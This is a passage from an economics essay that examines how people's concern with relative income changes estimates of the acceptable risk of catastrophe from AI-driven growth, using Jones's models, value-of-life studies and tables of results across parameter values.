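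**α = 0.5.** The median of the five choice-experiment samples is the Costa Rican one, with a mean of 0.40 to 0.45. The Japanese trend, the trend among American men and Luttmer's price-adjusted estimate are also close to 0.5. The main difficulty is that life satisfaction differs so much between rich and poor countries. If α is 0.5, either people compare themselves partly with foreigners, or rich countries have other advantages that make their residents more satisfied. Rich countries certainly have some such advantages, but nobody has shown that these are enough to explain the difference.

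The best support for an α of **0.75** comes from Luttmer's instrumented regression, the upper estimate for Swedes and the American trend. Daily mood also seems to depend heavily on relative income. But if α is 0.75, satisfaction should rise with income only a quarter as steeply between countries as within them. A slope of 0.40 within countries would then imply 0.10 between them, but Gallup's figure is 0.378. Anyone defending 0.75 would have to attribute most of this slope to people comparing their incomes with others' worldwide, or to things other than income.

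Zero is more useful as a benchmark than as a low estimate. Modellers use it when they leave comparison out, and Stevenson and Wolfers consider their evidence consistent with it. But anyone who thinks zero is correct needs another explanation for the evidence from Norwegian tax records, the University of California pay website and the choices of most Costa Rican students.

### What economists of taxation and climate chose

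Wendner and Goulder based their range for α only on choices between imagined situations. They reanalysed data from several such studies with two statistical methods, one that assumes α follows a bell curve across the population and one that makes no assumption about its distribution. The resulting means ran from 0.20 to 0.65. They adopted a range of 0.2 to 0.4, which covers only the lower part of these results.

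Even these values make a large difference to the cost of taxation. An additional dollar of tax revenue usually costs people more than a dollar, because taxes discourage work. In one of Wendner and Goulder's calculations, which uses a 40 percent tax rate, the extra cost is 14 cents if α is zero. It falls to 8 cents if α is 0.2 and to zero if α is 0.4, because the tax then exactly corrects for the harm that spending does to other people's relative position.

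Johansson-Stenman and Sterner (2013), in *Discounting and Relative Consumption*, asked how comparison should affect the discount rate in climate economics, which determines how much it is worth spending today to prevent future damage. They put the average from choice experiments at around 0.5, cite Wendner and Goulder's 0.2 to 0.4, and say that happiness studies such as Luttmer's suggest a value close to 1. The last figure looks too high given Luttmer's instrumented estimate and the comparisons between countries. Johansson-Stenman and Sterner plot their results for the whole range from 0 to 1 rather than settling on one value.

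The conventional rule sets the discount rate equal to the rate of impatience plus γ times the growth rate. The economist Martin Weitzman considered impatience of 2 percent, a γ of 2 and growth of 2 percent, which give a discount rate of 6 percent. If α is 0.5, Johansson-Stenman and Sterner's formula lowers the rate to 5 percent in the ratio form and 4 percent in the difference form. An extra dollar loses value more slowly when everyone gets richer than when one person does, so future damage counts for more. The ratio form leaves the rate unchanged if γ is 1, the value Nicholas Stern used in his review of climate economics.

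These calculations show which values of α other economists consider reasonable, but their results don't apply to Jones's question. The discount rate depends on how quickly the value of a dollar changes over time. A constant α removes the same share of that value every year, so its effect cancels out when comparing one year with another. It doesn't cancel out in Jones's gamble, which compares the gains from growth with the loss of life.

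### Whether α would stay constant

Turri (2026), in *Human, All Too Human Growth*, argues that economists should not expect α to be constant. One reason is that people may start to care about status only once they have met their basic needs. The other is that growth can supply ever more goods but can't put more people ahead of the average, so position becomes scarcer relative to goods.

Turri turns the second idea into a formula. With c for a person's consumption and c̄ for that of others, wellbeing depends on

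[(1 − ζ)c^((η−1)/η) + ζ(c/c̄)^((η−1)/η)]^(η/(η−1))

The parameter η describes how easily absolute consumption can make up for low relative consumption. If η is 1, the formula reduces to the ratio form and α is constant. If η is below 1, each is a poor substitute for the other. When everyone has the same consumption and today's level is set to 1, ζ is today's α, and the formula implies that

α/(1 − α) = ζ/(1 − ζ) × c^((1−η)/η)

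As c grows, α therefore moves towards 1, at a rate that depends on η. Turri does not estimate η, so the next table uses two invented values for it, starting from an α of 0.25.

| Everyone's consumption, as a multiple of today's | α if η = 0.9 | α if η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| 55 | 0.34 | 0.95 |

With η at 0.5 and logarithmic utility, a 55-fold rise in everyone's income has the same total value as it would with a constant α of about 0.67. Someone who accepts an α of 0.25 for today's incomes could therefore still have reason to use the high value for very large gains. For a rise of 50 or 60 percent, the difference is small because α would only reach about 0.34.

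Growth statistics can't show whether Turri is right about people's preferences. Turri proves that in standard growth models with a constant α, the economy grows at the same rate whether or not people take into account how their consumption affects others. If α rises, the two growth rates differ, but nobody can observe the economy in which people take the effect into account.

Differences between rich and poor countries are more informative. If η is 0.5 and α is 0.5 in a country with an income of $60,000 per person, α would be 0.2 in a country with $15,000. If people compare themselves only with compatriots, the slope of satisfaction between countries should then be almost 40 percent flatter at the higher income. Stevenson and Wolfers found that the slope was steeper among richer countries, though usually not significantly. This counts against α rising rapidly with income. But if α were only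 0.25 at $60,000, the slope would flatten by about a fifth, which could easily go undetected in the surveys.

Survey answers don't suggest that comparison matters more to the rich either. In the European Social Survey, Clark and Senik found that people with twice the household income rated income comparisons only 0.04 points less important on a scale from 0 to 6. Comparisons also tended to matter more in poorer countries. Slovaks scored 0.83 points higher than Austrians with similar characteristics, but Spaniards (0.61) and Swedes (0.33) also scored well above the Austrians, so national income can't explain all the differences. These answers measure how important people consider comparison, while α is a share of the benefit of income, so α need not be higher where the answers are higher.

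Johansson-Stenman and Sterner think the remaining evidence tentatively favours an α that rises with income, but Wendner and Goulder note that it conflicts. McBride's happiness data and Solnick and Hemenway's questions suggest that people care more about relative income at higher incomes, while the Swedish grandchild experiment found no such increase. A constant α is a reasonable default for moderate gains, but it is a guess for a 50-fold gain. If that guess is wrong, the true α is probably higher, because growth can't raise everyone's relative position.

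### If most people fall behind the average

The calculations so far assume that everyone's income grows in the same proportion. But most of the gains from AI might go to the people who own it. Average income would then rise faster than most people's income, and comparison with others could take away more than the share α of their gain.

With logarithmic utility, the change in a person's wellbeing is

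ln(growth in own income) − α × ln(growth in comparison income)

in units where the own-income slope is 1. Suppose everyone starts with the same income and AI multiplies the average by 10. Nine in ten people see their own income double, and the remaining tenth become 82 times as rich. If everyone compares themselves with the average, a person in the majority gains ln 2 − α ln 10.

| α | Change for the nine in ten whose income doubles | Average change over everyone | Change if everyone's income rises tenfold |
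|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 1.06 | 2.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.49 | 1.73 |
| 0.5 | −0.46 | −0.09 | 1.15 |
| 0.75 | −1.03 | −0.66 | 0.58 |

The majority break even at an α of 0.30. At an α of 0.5, doubling their income leaves them as badly off as a 37 percent pay cut would if nobody else's income changed. The average change in well-being across everyone is also slightly negative, although nobody has become poorer.

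The result depends heavily on whom people compare themselves with. Of the Europeans in the survey who named someone, most named colleagues, whose incomes would probably double too. If people in the majority compare themselves only with each other, they gain (1 − α) ln 2, which is 0.35 when α is 0.5. They suffer the loss in the table only if they compare their incomes with an average that a small group of owners has pulled up. They might do so if they saw a lot of the owners' way of life, or if the owners' spending changed what counts as a normal home or school.

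Existing inequality also does more harm when people compare their consumption with others'. Suppose that, without comparison, average well-being would stay the same if total consumption were 20 percent lower but equally shared. With an α of 0.5 in the ratio form, Turri's formula raises this figure to 36 percent. A fall in consumption hurts less when others' consumption falls too, so society could give up more of it in exchange for equality. If α is constant, the figure for a given degree of inequality stays at 36 percent as the economy grows. If α rises with consumption, as in Turri's model, the figure eventually gets close to 100 percent even for slight inequality.

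### Whether envy should count

Some people would refuse on principle to count these losses. They would say that if a neighbour gets richer without taking anything from me, my resentment is not a harm that governments should prevent. According to Luttmer, the economist Martin Feldstein argued in 1998 that higher incomes at the top are a pure improvement if they make nobody else poorer, and that policy should deal with poverty instead. Feldstein called people who feel worse off when the rich get richer "spiteful egalitarians". On this view, a planner should set α to zero however strongly people compare themselves with others.

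Luttmer replies that whether people suffer from comparing themselves with others is an empirical question, even if one then decides on moral grounds to ignore that suffering. Wendner and Goulder leave the ethical question open but point out that anyone who cares about economic efficiency has to take these effects seriously. A planner who counts the pleasure of a new car without asking whether that pleasure is admirable needs a reason to treat envy differently.

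Envy is also only part of what α measures. Luttmer quotes Adam Smith on how mortifying it is to expose one's distress to the public, which is closer to shame. Relative income also helps decide who gets the best-located homes and the most sought-after university places, which growth doesn't make more plentiful as it does cars. A planner who disregarded envy could still have reason to count shame and the competition for these homes and university places.

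Setting α to zero has a further problem. A planner who considers comparison illegitimate should delete the comparison term, β₂ ln(y/y*), from the Clark equation. But that term doesn't change when everyone's income rises by the same small proportion x, so equally shared growth is worth β₁x with or without it.

Setting α to zero instead gives each person the gain implied by the full own-income slope, (β₁ + β₂)x. That gain includes the pleasure of getting ahead, which nobody experiences when all incomes rise together. To justify including it, a planner would have to count people's pleasure in their own rise but ignore their displeasure at everyone else's. If pleasure in being ahead is as suspect as envy, the planner should exclude both, and the gain is again β₁x.

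The ethical view does matter when gains are unequal. In the example with an α of 0.5, a planner who deletes the comparison term would count the nine in ten people whose income doubles as gaining 0.35 instead of losing 0.46. The average change over everyone would be 0.53 instead of −0.09. Feldstein's argument was about this kind of growth, in which the rich gain more than everyone else and nobody becomes poorer.

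## How the range changes the acceptable risk of catastrophe

People who compare their incomes with others' gain less from shared growth, but they would still lose their whole lives in an extinction. The acceptable risk, δ*, should therefore fall as α rises, but how far it falls depends on what the model's value of life measures. Jones bases that value largely on the extra pay workers accept for dangerous jobs, and income comparison affects that pay too.

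### What payments for safety leave out

Frank and Sunstein (2001), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Relative Position*, illustrate the problem using two workers who each choose between a safe job at $300 a week and a risky one at $350. Safety is worth $100 a week to each of them, so both would take the safe job if they cared only about safety and what their pay could buy. But to each of them, earning more than the other is worth another $100 a week, and earning less is as bad as losing $100 a week.

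If one worker takes the safe job, the other values the safe job at $400 ($300 in pay and $100 in safety) and the risky one at $450 ($350 in pay and $100 for being ahead). If one takes the risky job, the other values the safe job at $300, because being behind takes away $100, and the risky one at $350. The risky job is better in both cases, so both workers take it. Each ends up with $350, but would have had $400 if both had chosen the safe job. An economist who watched them would conclude that they value safety at less than $50 a week, though it is worth $100 to them.

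The same bias affects v. A worker who gives up pay for safety can buy less and also falls behind other people. In the Clark equation, losing a small share x of income costs (β₁ + β₂)x if one person loses it, but only β₁x if everyone does. If L is the wellbeing that a person gets from a year of life, then

v = L/(β₁ + β₂) = 6

L/β₁ = v/(1 − α)

The second line gives the value of a year of life in consumption that everyone gains or loses together, which is the kind AI growth provides. A year of life is worth 8 years of such consumption if α is 0.25, 12 years (about $480,000 for an average American) if α is 0.5, and 24 years if α is 0.75.

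Frank and Sunstein's own corrections are smaller. They measure how strongly people compare incomes by the "elasticity of position", the percentage by which a person's income must rise to make up for a 1 percent rise in other people's. This equals α in the Clark equation. The lowest estimate they found, from Dutch survey data, was about a third. From this, they reason that a worker who would pay $1,000 for a small reduction in the risk of death would pay $1,333 if everyone else paid too.

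The formula gives $1,500. Frank and Sunstein add a third of the original $1,000 because a payment that everyone makes doesn't lower anyone's relative income. But everyone also pays the extra $333, so the same reasoning justifies another $111, then $37, and so on. Including the first $333, these additions sum to $500.

Their second estimate comes from pay within firms. Estate agents earned 70 cents more for each extra dollar they brought in, car salespeople 24 cents, and research chemists less than 9 cents. Frank and Sunstein suggest that highly productive workers accept less pay than they are worth in exchange for outranking their colleagues, especially in jobs where colleagues work closely together. After allowing for other causes, they calculate that a chemist would be equally happy with a $4,000 raise that no one else received or a $10,000 raise for everyone in the group. That implies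 an α of 0.6, though they call the calculation "back-of-the-envelope", and firms may have other reasons for paying chemists similar amounts.

An α of 0.6 would multiply the value of life by 2.5, but Frank and Sunstein multiply it by only 1.75. This is because colleagues usually share the same level of safety, so someone who moves to a safer, lower-paying firm falls behind friends and neighbours but not behind the new colleagues. If colleagues account for half of all comparison, the factor is (1 − α/2)/(1 − α), or 1.75. Frank and Sunstein make the same adjustment to the Dutch estimate and get an increase of 17 percent. They conclude that the government should raise its value of a statistical life from $4 million to between $4.7 million and $7 million.

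The same percentages would raise Jones's v from 6 to between 7 and 10.5. If workers make half of their comparisons with colleagues and α is 0.5, the corrected v is 9, instead of the 12 given by the full factor, 1/(1 − α). The calculations below use the full factor, so they overstate the effect of α if the workers in wage studies mostly compare themselves with colleagues who run the same risks.

### How long to run the AI

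Jones does not include income comparisons, so every result here with α above zero is a new calculation, not a published finding. These calculations keep Jones's other assumptions and replace v with v/(1 − α).

This replacement is exact if utility is logarithmic. It is also exact for any γ in the difference and additive forms, when γ is the curvature that applies to growth shared by everyone. In the difference form, a person who consumes the same as everyone else gets u((1 − α)c), and multiplying consumption by a constant doesn't change the curvature. In the additive form, the comparison term stays constant when everyone grows together, so only the absolute term matters. (α in that form is its value at today's incomes. It can rise later, but the curvature of the absolute term already accounts for this.)

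In the logarithmic case of the running-time model, society should now use the AI until v(c)/(1 − α) reaches g/δ, with v(c) calculated from people's wellbeing at that point. More generally, it should stop when a year of life is worth g/δ years of shared consumption. With growth of 10 percent and a yearly risk of 1 percent, g/δ is 10.

| α | Value of a year of life at the start | Years of use, γ = 1 | Rise in consumption, γ = 1 | Total risk, γ = 1 | Total risk, γ = 2 |
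|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% | 4.4% |
| 0.2 | 7.5 | 25 | 12-fold | 22% | 2.5% |
| 0.25 | 8 | 20 | 7-fold | 18% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 8.6 | 14 | 4-fold | 13% | 1.4% |
| 0.4 or more | 10 or more | 0 | None | 0 | 0 |

With logarithmic utility, the low estimate of α, 0.25, almost halves the total risk that society should take. With the central estimate of 0.5, society shouldn't use the AI at all. The threshold is

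α = 1 − vδ/g = 1 − 6/10 = 0.4

This threshold is the same for every γ and for all three ways of modeling comparison, because it depends only on whether the first small increase in consumption is worth the first small risk. Curvature affects only larger changes.

The threshold is much more sensitive to the yearly risk, which Jones made up. If that risk is 1.5 percent, an α of 0.1 is enough to rule out using the AI. If it is 0.5 percent, α has to reach 0.7. Halving Jones's yearly risk to 0.5 percent also cancels the effect of the central estimate of α, 0.5, on the total risk. With logarithmic utility, society would then run the AI for 80 years and accept a total risk of 33 percent, the same as in Jones's original example.

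### The one-time gamble

Jones's other model doesn't need a yearly risk and changes more gradually as α rises. With logarithmic utility, today's standard of living contributes v/(1 − α) units of wellbeing a year. At a discount rate of 2 percent, this adds up to 50 times that amount over all future years. Growth at a rate g adds another 2,500g, which is 50 units without AI and 250 with it. The acceptable risk is the gain of 200 units divided by total welfare with AI:

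δ* = 200 / (50v/(1 − α) + 250) = 4 / (v/(1 − α) + 5)

When γ is 2, the same steps give

δ* = 1 / (3v/(1 − α) + 2.5)

The next table gives the acceptable risk across the range of α for the difference and additive forms. The second row uses a γ of 1.26, which rounds to the 1.3 that Layard and colleagues estimated from happiness surveys.

| Curvature γ | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
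| 1 | 36% | 31% | 24% | 14% |
| 1.26 | 17% | 14% | 10% | 5% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 3.8% | 2.6% | 1.3% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

At the central estimate of α, the acceptable risk falls by about a third with logarithmic utility and by nearly half when γ is 2 or 3. The fall is smaller with logarithmic utility because growth then makes up a large part of total welfare with AI. Income comparison lowers the value of that growth, which reduces what society would lose in a catastrophe as well as what it would gain from AI.

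The curvature of utility, γ, matters more than α over most of the range economists consider. Raising γ from 1 to 2 divides the acceptable risk by more than seven. With logarithmic utility, α would have to be 0.92, well above the high estimate, to have the same effect. Raising γ from 1 to just 1.13 lowers the acceptable risk as much as raising α from 0 to 0.5. Someone unsure whether γ is 1 or 2 would learn more about δ* by settling that than by measuring α precisely.

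If success brought infinite consumption at once, a planner with logarithmic utility would accept any risk short of certain extinction, for any α below 1. An α of 0.5, for example, halves the gain, but half of an infinite gain is still infinite. With γ at 2, utility has a ceiling, so the gain is finite and the acceptable risk is 7.1 percent if α is zero and 3.8 percent if α is 0.5. Growiec and Prettner similarly conclude that their case for caution can fail only if utility has no ceiling, and comparison with others doesn't create one if α is constant.

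An α of 0.5 has the same effect in these formulas as doubling v, and the value of life is itself uncertain. Frank and Sunstein report that federal agencies had used values of a statistical life from $1.5 million, at the Federal Aviation Administration, to $5.8 million, at the Environmental Protection Agency. The second figure is nearly four times the first, and raising α from 0 to 0.75 would change the value of a year of life by about the same factor.

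### How people compare

The ratio form gives different results when γ is above 1. If everyone consumes the same amount, c, wellbeing in that form depends on c^(1−α). With an α of 0.5, growth therefore adds as much to wellbeing as growth at half the rate would if people didn't compare themselves with others, so 10 percent growth is equivalent to 5 percent, and 2 percent to 1 percent.

The gamble on AI can be more attractive when wellbeing would rise more slowly without it. When γ is 2, ordinary growth would bring people much of the way to the ceiling on utility even if society rejected the AI. Comparing incomes slows people's progress toward that ceiling, which leaves more for the AI to add. With an α of 0.5, adopting the AI raises the discounted sum of wellbeing from 316.7 to 335.7 units, a gain of 19, compared with 16.7 when α is zero.

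| Curvature γ, ratio form | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 31% | 24% | 14% |
| 1.26 | 17% | 16% | 14% | 10% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 5.3% | 5.7% | 5.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.2% | 2.6% | 3.0% |

So at a γ of 2, the acceptable risk rises slightly instead of falling by almost half, and at a γ of 3 it rises throughout the range of α. It falls to zero in every row if α approaches 1, because shared growth then has no value. The ratio form in effect makes two changes to Jones's model. It raises the value of a year of life to v/(1 − α), which lowers the acceptable risk, but it also lowers the curvature that applies to shared growth to

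1 + (1 − α)(γ − 1)

This second change raises the acceptable risk. When γ is 2 the two nearly cancel.

The choice of form matters even more if γ comes from the risks that individuals take with their own income. Suppose that an average earner treats such risks as someone with a γ of 2 would, and that α is 0.5. Each form then implies a different curvature for growth that everyone shares:

| How people compare | Curvature for shared growth | Acceptable risk |
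|---|---|---|
| They don't (α = 0) | 2 | 4.9% |
| Difference form | 1 | 24% |
| Ratio form | 1.5 | 5.7% |
| Additive form with logarithmic comparison | 3 | 1.0% |

In the difference form, only consumption above half the average counts. An average earner who alone loses 10 percent of their consumption loses 20 percent of the part that counts, so they will avoid gambles they would accept if everyone's income moved together. In the additive form, the comparison term has a curvature of 1, so the absolute term must have a curvature of 3 for the two to average 2.

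The 24 percent deserves little weight. With an α of 0.5, utility in the difference form is undefined for anyone who consumes less than half the average, as many people do. Johansson-Stenman and colleagues also found that the ratio form fitted their students' choices better. The additive result is harder to dismiss, but it requires the absolute benefit of income to level off quickly, whereas satisfaction doesn't level off between today's middle-income and rich countries. If individual gambles imply a γ of 2, the ratio form seems the most reasonable of the three, and comparison then hardly changes the acceptable risk. If γ is close to 1, as happiness data suggest, comparison lowers the acceptable risk in both the ratio and additive forms.

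### Longer lives and unequal gains

Income comparison has much less effect on the acceptable risk if AI also halves mortality. With γ at 2, the acceptable risk in the difference and additive forms falls only from 29 percent when α is 0 to 27 percent when α is 0.5 and 26 percent when α is 0.75.

Most of the benefit in this case comes from living longer. Halving mortality lowers the discount rate from 2 to 1.5 percent, which would justify a risk of 1 − 1.5/2, or 25 percent, even if faster growth were worth nothing. Faster growth adds about 4 percentage points, and only those depend on α. With logarithmic utility, growth contributes more, so the acceptable risk falls further as α rises, from 59 percent at α = 0 to 48 percent at α = 0.5.

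These results assume that the value people place on a long life doesn't depend on how long others live. If people also cared about outliving others, doubling everyone's life expectancy would be worth less to each person than doubling theirs alone, and the acceptable risk could fall further. There is no obvious reason to expect people to compare lifespans as strongly as they compare incomes, since one person living to see their grandchildren grow up doesn't stop others from doing the same.

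Unequal gains would make α more important. In the previous section's example, average income rises tenfold, but income only doubles for nine in ten people. Suppose utility is logarithmic, the rise happens at once, and incomes would otherwise stay the same. If everyone's income rose tenfold, the acceptable risk would be 28 percent with an α of zero and 16 percent with an α of 0.5. With the unequal gains, it would be 15 percent with an α of zero, 8 percent at 0.25, and zero at 0.46 or above.

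This calculation assumes that everyone compares themselves with the national average. If the owners of AI and the rest of the population compare themselves only with people in their own group, the acceptable risk with an α of 0.5 is about 8 percent. A larger risk could therefore be acceptable in an economy where most people rarely see how the owners live than in one with the same incomes where they see it every day. This result is uncomfortable because hiding the owners' wealth would raise the acceptable risk without giving anyone more to spend.

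### Whether workers' pay really understates the value of life

All the reductions in δ* depend on the claim that what individuals pay for safety understates its value to society as a whole. Kniesner and Viscusi (2002), in *A Cost-Benefit Analysis*, reject that claim and say that regulators should leave their estimates unchanged. A longer summary of the paper gives several reasons. A catalogue lists that summary, apparently by mistake, as Crocker and Moran (2002), *Economic Position Does Not Matter*.

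Researchers can't establish from a statistical model whom a worker actually compares themselves with. They have to choose a reference group in advance, and the effect they find may not come from that group. This is a serious problem for estimating α, as the studies of neighbours and colleagues show, but it doesn't imply that α is zero. Leaving v at 6 for AI growth also assumes a value for α.

The summary also argues that relative position has little effect on personal decisions, but a study by the economists David Neumark and Andrew Postlewaite, cited by Frank and Sunstein, suggests otherwise. Among women whose sisters did not have jobs, a woman was 16 to 25 percent more likely to work outside the home if her sister's husband earned more than her own husband. The study is evidence that people compare incomes, but it doesn't show how large α is. It also fits the ratio form with γ above 1 better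 than the logarithmic equation, because in that form a richer reference group makes each extra dollar more valuable, which gives people a reason to work more. In the logarithmic equation, a richer reference group doesn't change the value of an extra dollar.

A stronger objection is that workers may also compare how safe their jobs are. Suppose that a share σ of what a person gains from greater safety disappears when everyone becomes equally safer. A year of life is then worth

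v(1 − σ)/(1 − α)

in shared consumption. If σ equals α, the two corrections cancel and v stays at 6. If people care more about relative safety than relative income, the corrected value is below 6.

Frank and Sunstein accept that relative safety may matter, but expect it to matter less than relative income because people can't easily see how safe others' jobs are. The Swedish survey by Carlsson and colleagues gives them some support, because respondents cared much less about their relative position in car safety than in income. If σ is 0.25 and α is 0.5, a year of life is worth 9 years of shared consumption. The acceptable risk is then 29 percent with logarithmic utility and 3.4 percent when γ is 2. Both figures are about halfway between the results with no correction and those with the full correction.

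The summary's most practical point is that almost doubling the value of life would have little effect on which regulations are worth adopting, and that careful studies already include values higher than the one Frank and Sunstein recommend. This may well be true of workplace rules, since a factor of two won't change whether a rule is worth adopting if its benefits are ten times its costs, or a tenth of them. But doubling v does change the answer to Jones's question. It lowers the acceptable one-time risk from 4.9 to 2.6 percent at a γ of 2, and lowers the total risk in the running-time model from 33 percent to zero with logarithmic utility.

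In *Value of a Statistical Life*, Kniesner and Viscusi (2005) later tested the argument with data on American workers. They estimated how wages vary with the risk of death in different industries and occupations. When they added each worker's wage rank within their state, either among all workers or among those of the same sex, the estimated value of life fell by 25 to 33 percent. They took Frank and Sunstein's theory to predict the opposite.

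The test has two weaknesses. First, wage rank is calculated from the wage that the equation is supposed to explain, so controlling for it probably removes some of the extra pay for danger along with any effect of status. Second, a lower estimate doesn't contradict the main claim, because Frank and Sunstein say that workers would pay more for safety if others paid too, and a regression on individual wages measures what workers accept on their own, even when it controls for rank.

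α still matters if the lower estimates are right. They would reduce v to between 4 and 4.5, which would raise the acceptable risk at a γ of 2 to between 6 and 7 percent without income comparison. At these values of v, an α of 0.5 in the difference or additive form lowers the acceptable risk to between 3.4 and 3.8 percent.

### If v already describes a shared sacrifice

One could instead treat 6 as the value of a year of life measured in consumption that everyone gives up together. This would make sense if the effect of people comparing their safety cancels the effect of their comparing incomes, or if v comes from choices about public programmes that everyone pays for. Then v needs no correction, and L/β₁ is 6 whatever the value of α.

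In that case, α drops out of the logarithmic, difference and additive results, because the value of life in the model is already expressed in units of shared growth. The acceptable risk is the same as in Jones's model, though unequal growth would still need a separate calculation.

The ratio form keeps only the second effect, the lower curvature for shared growth. With γ at 2, the acceptable risk rises from 4.9 percent without comparison to 6.8 percent at an α of 0.25, 10 percent at 0.5 and 17 percent at 0.75. A planner who accepts both the ratio form and this reading of v should therefore take more risk if people care more about relative income.

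Growiec and Prettner's model also shows why the source of v matters. They set utility to zero at subsistence instead of fitting it to workers' pay. If that zero applies to a society in which everyone lives at subsistence, making logarithmic utility depend partly on relative income multiplies wellbeing by 1 − α with and without AI. The factor cancels, so the tolerable risk stays at 45 percent for any α below 1.

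The individual reading is more natural for Jones's calibration, because the calibration relies so heavily on wages. Researchers could test that reading more directly by asking some people what they would pay for a safer job if only their own income fell, and others what they would pay if everyone gave up the same income for the same safety. If α is 0.5 and people don't compare their safety with others', the second group should be willing to pay twice as much for a small improvement. The question would have to make clear that the answer doesn't affect other people's safety, since respondents might otherwise offer more to protect them.
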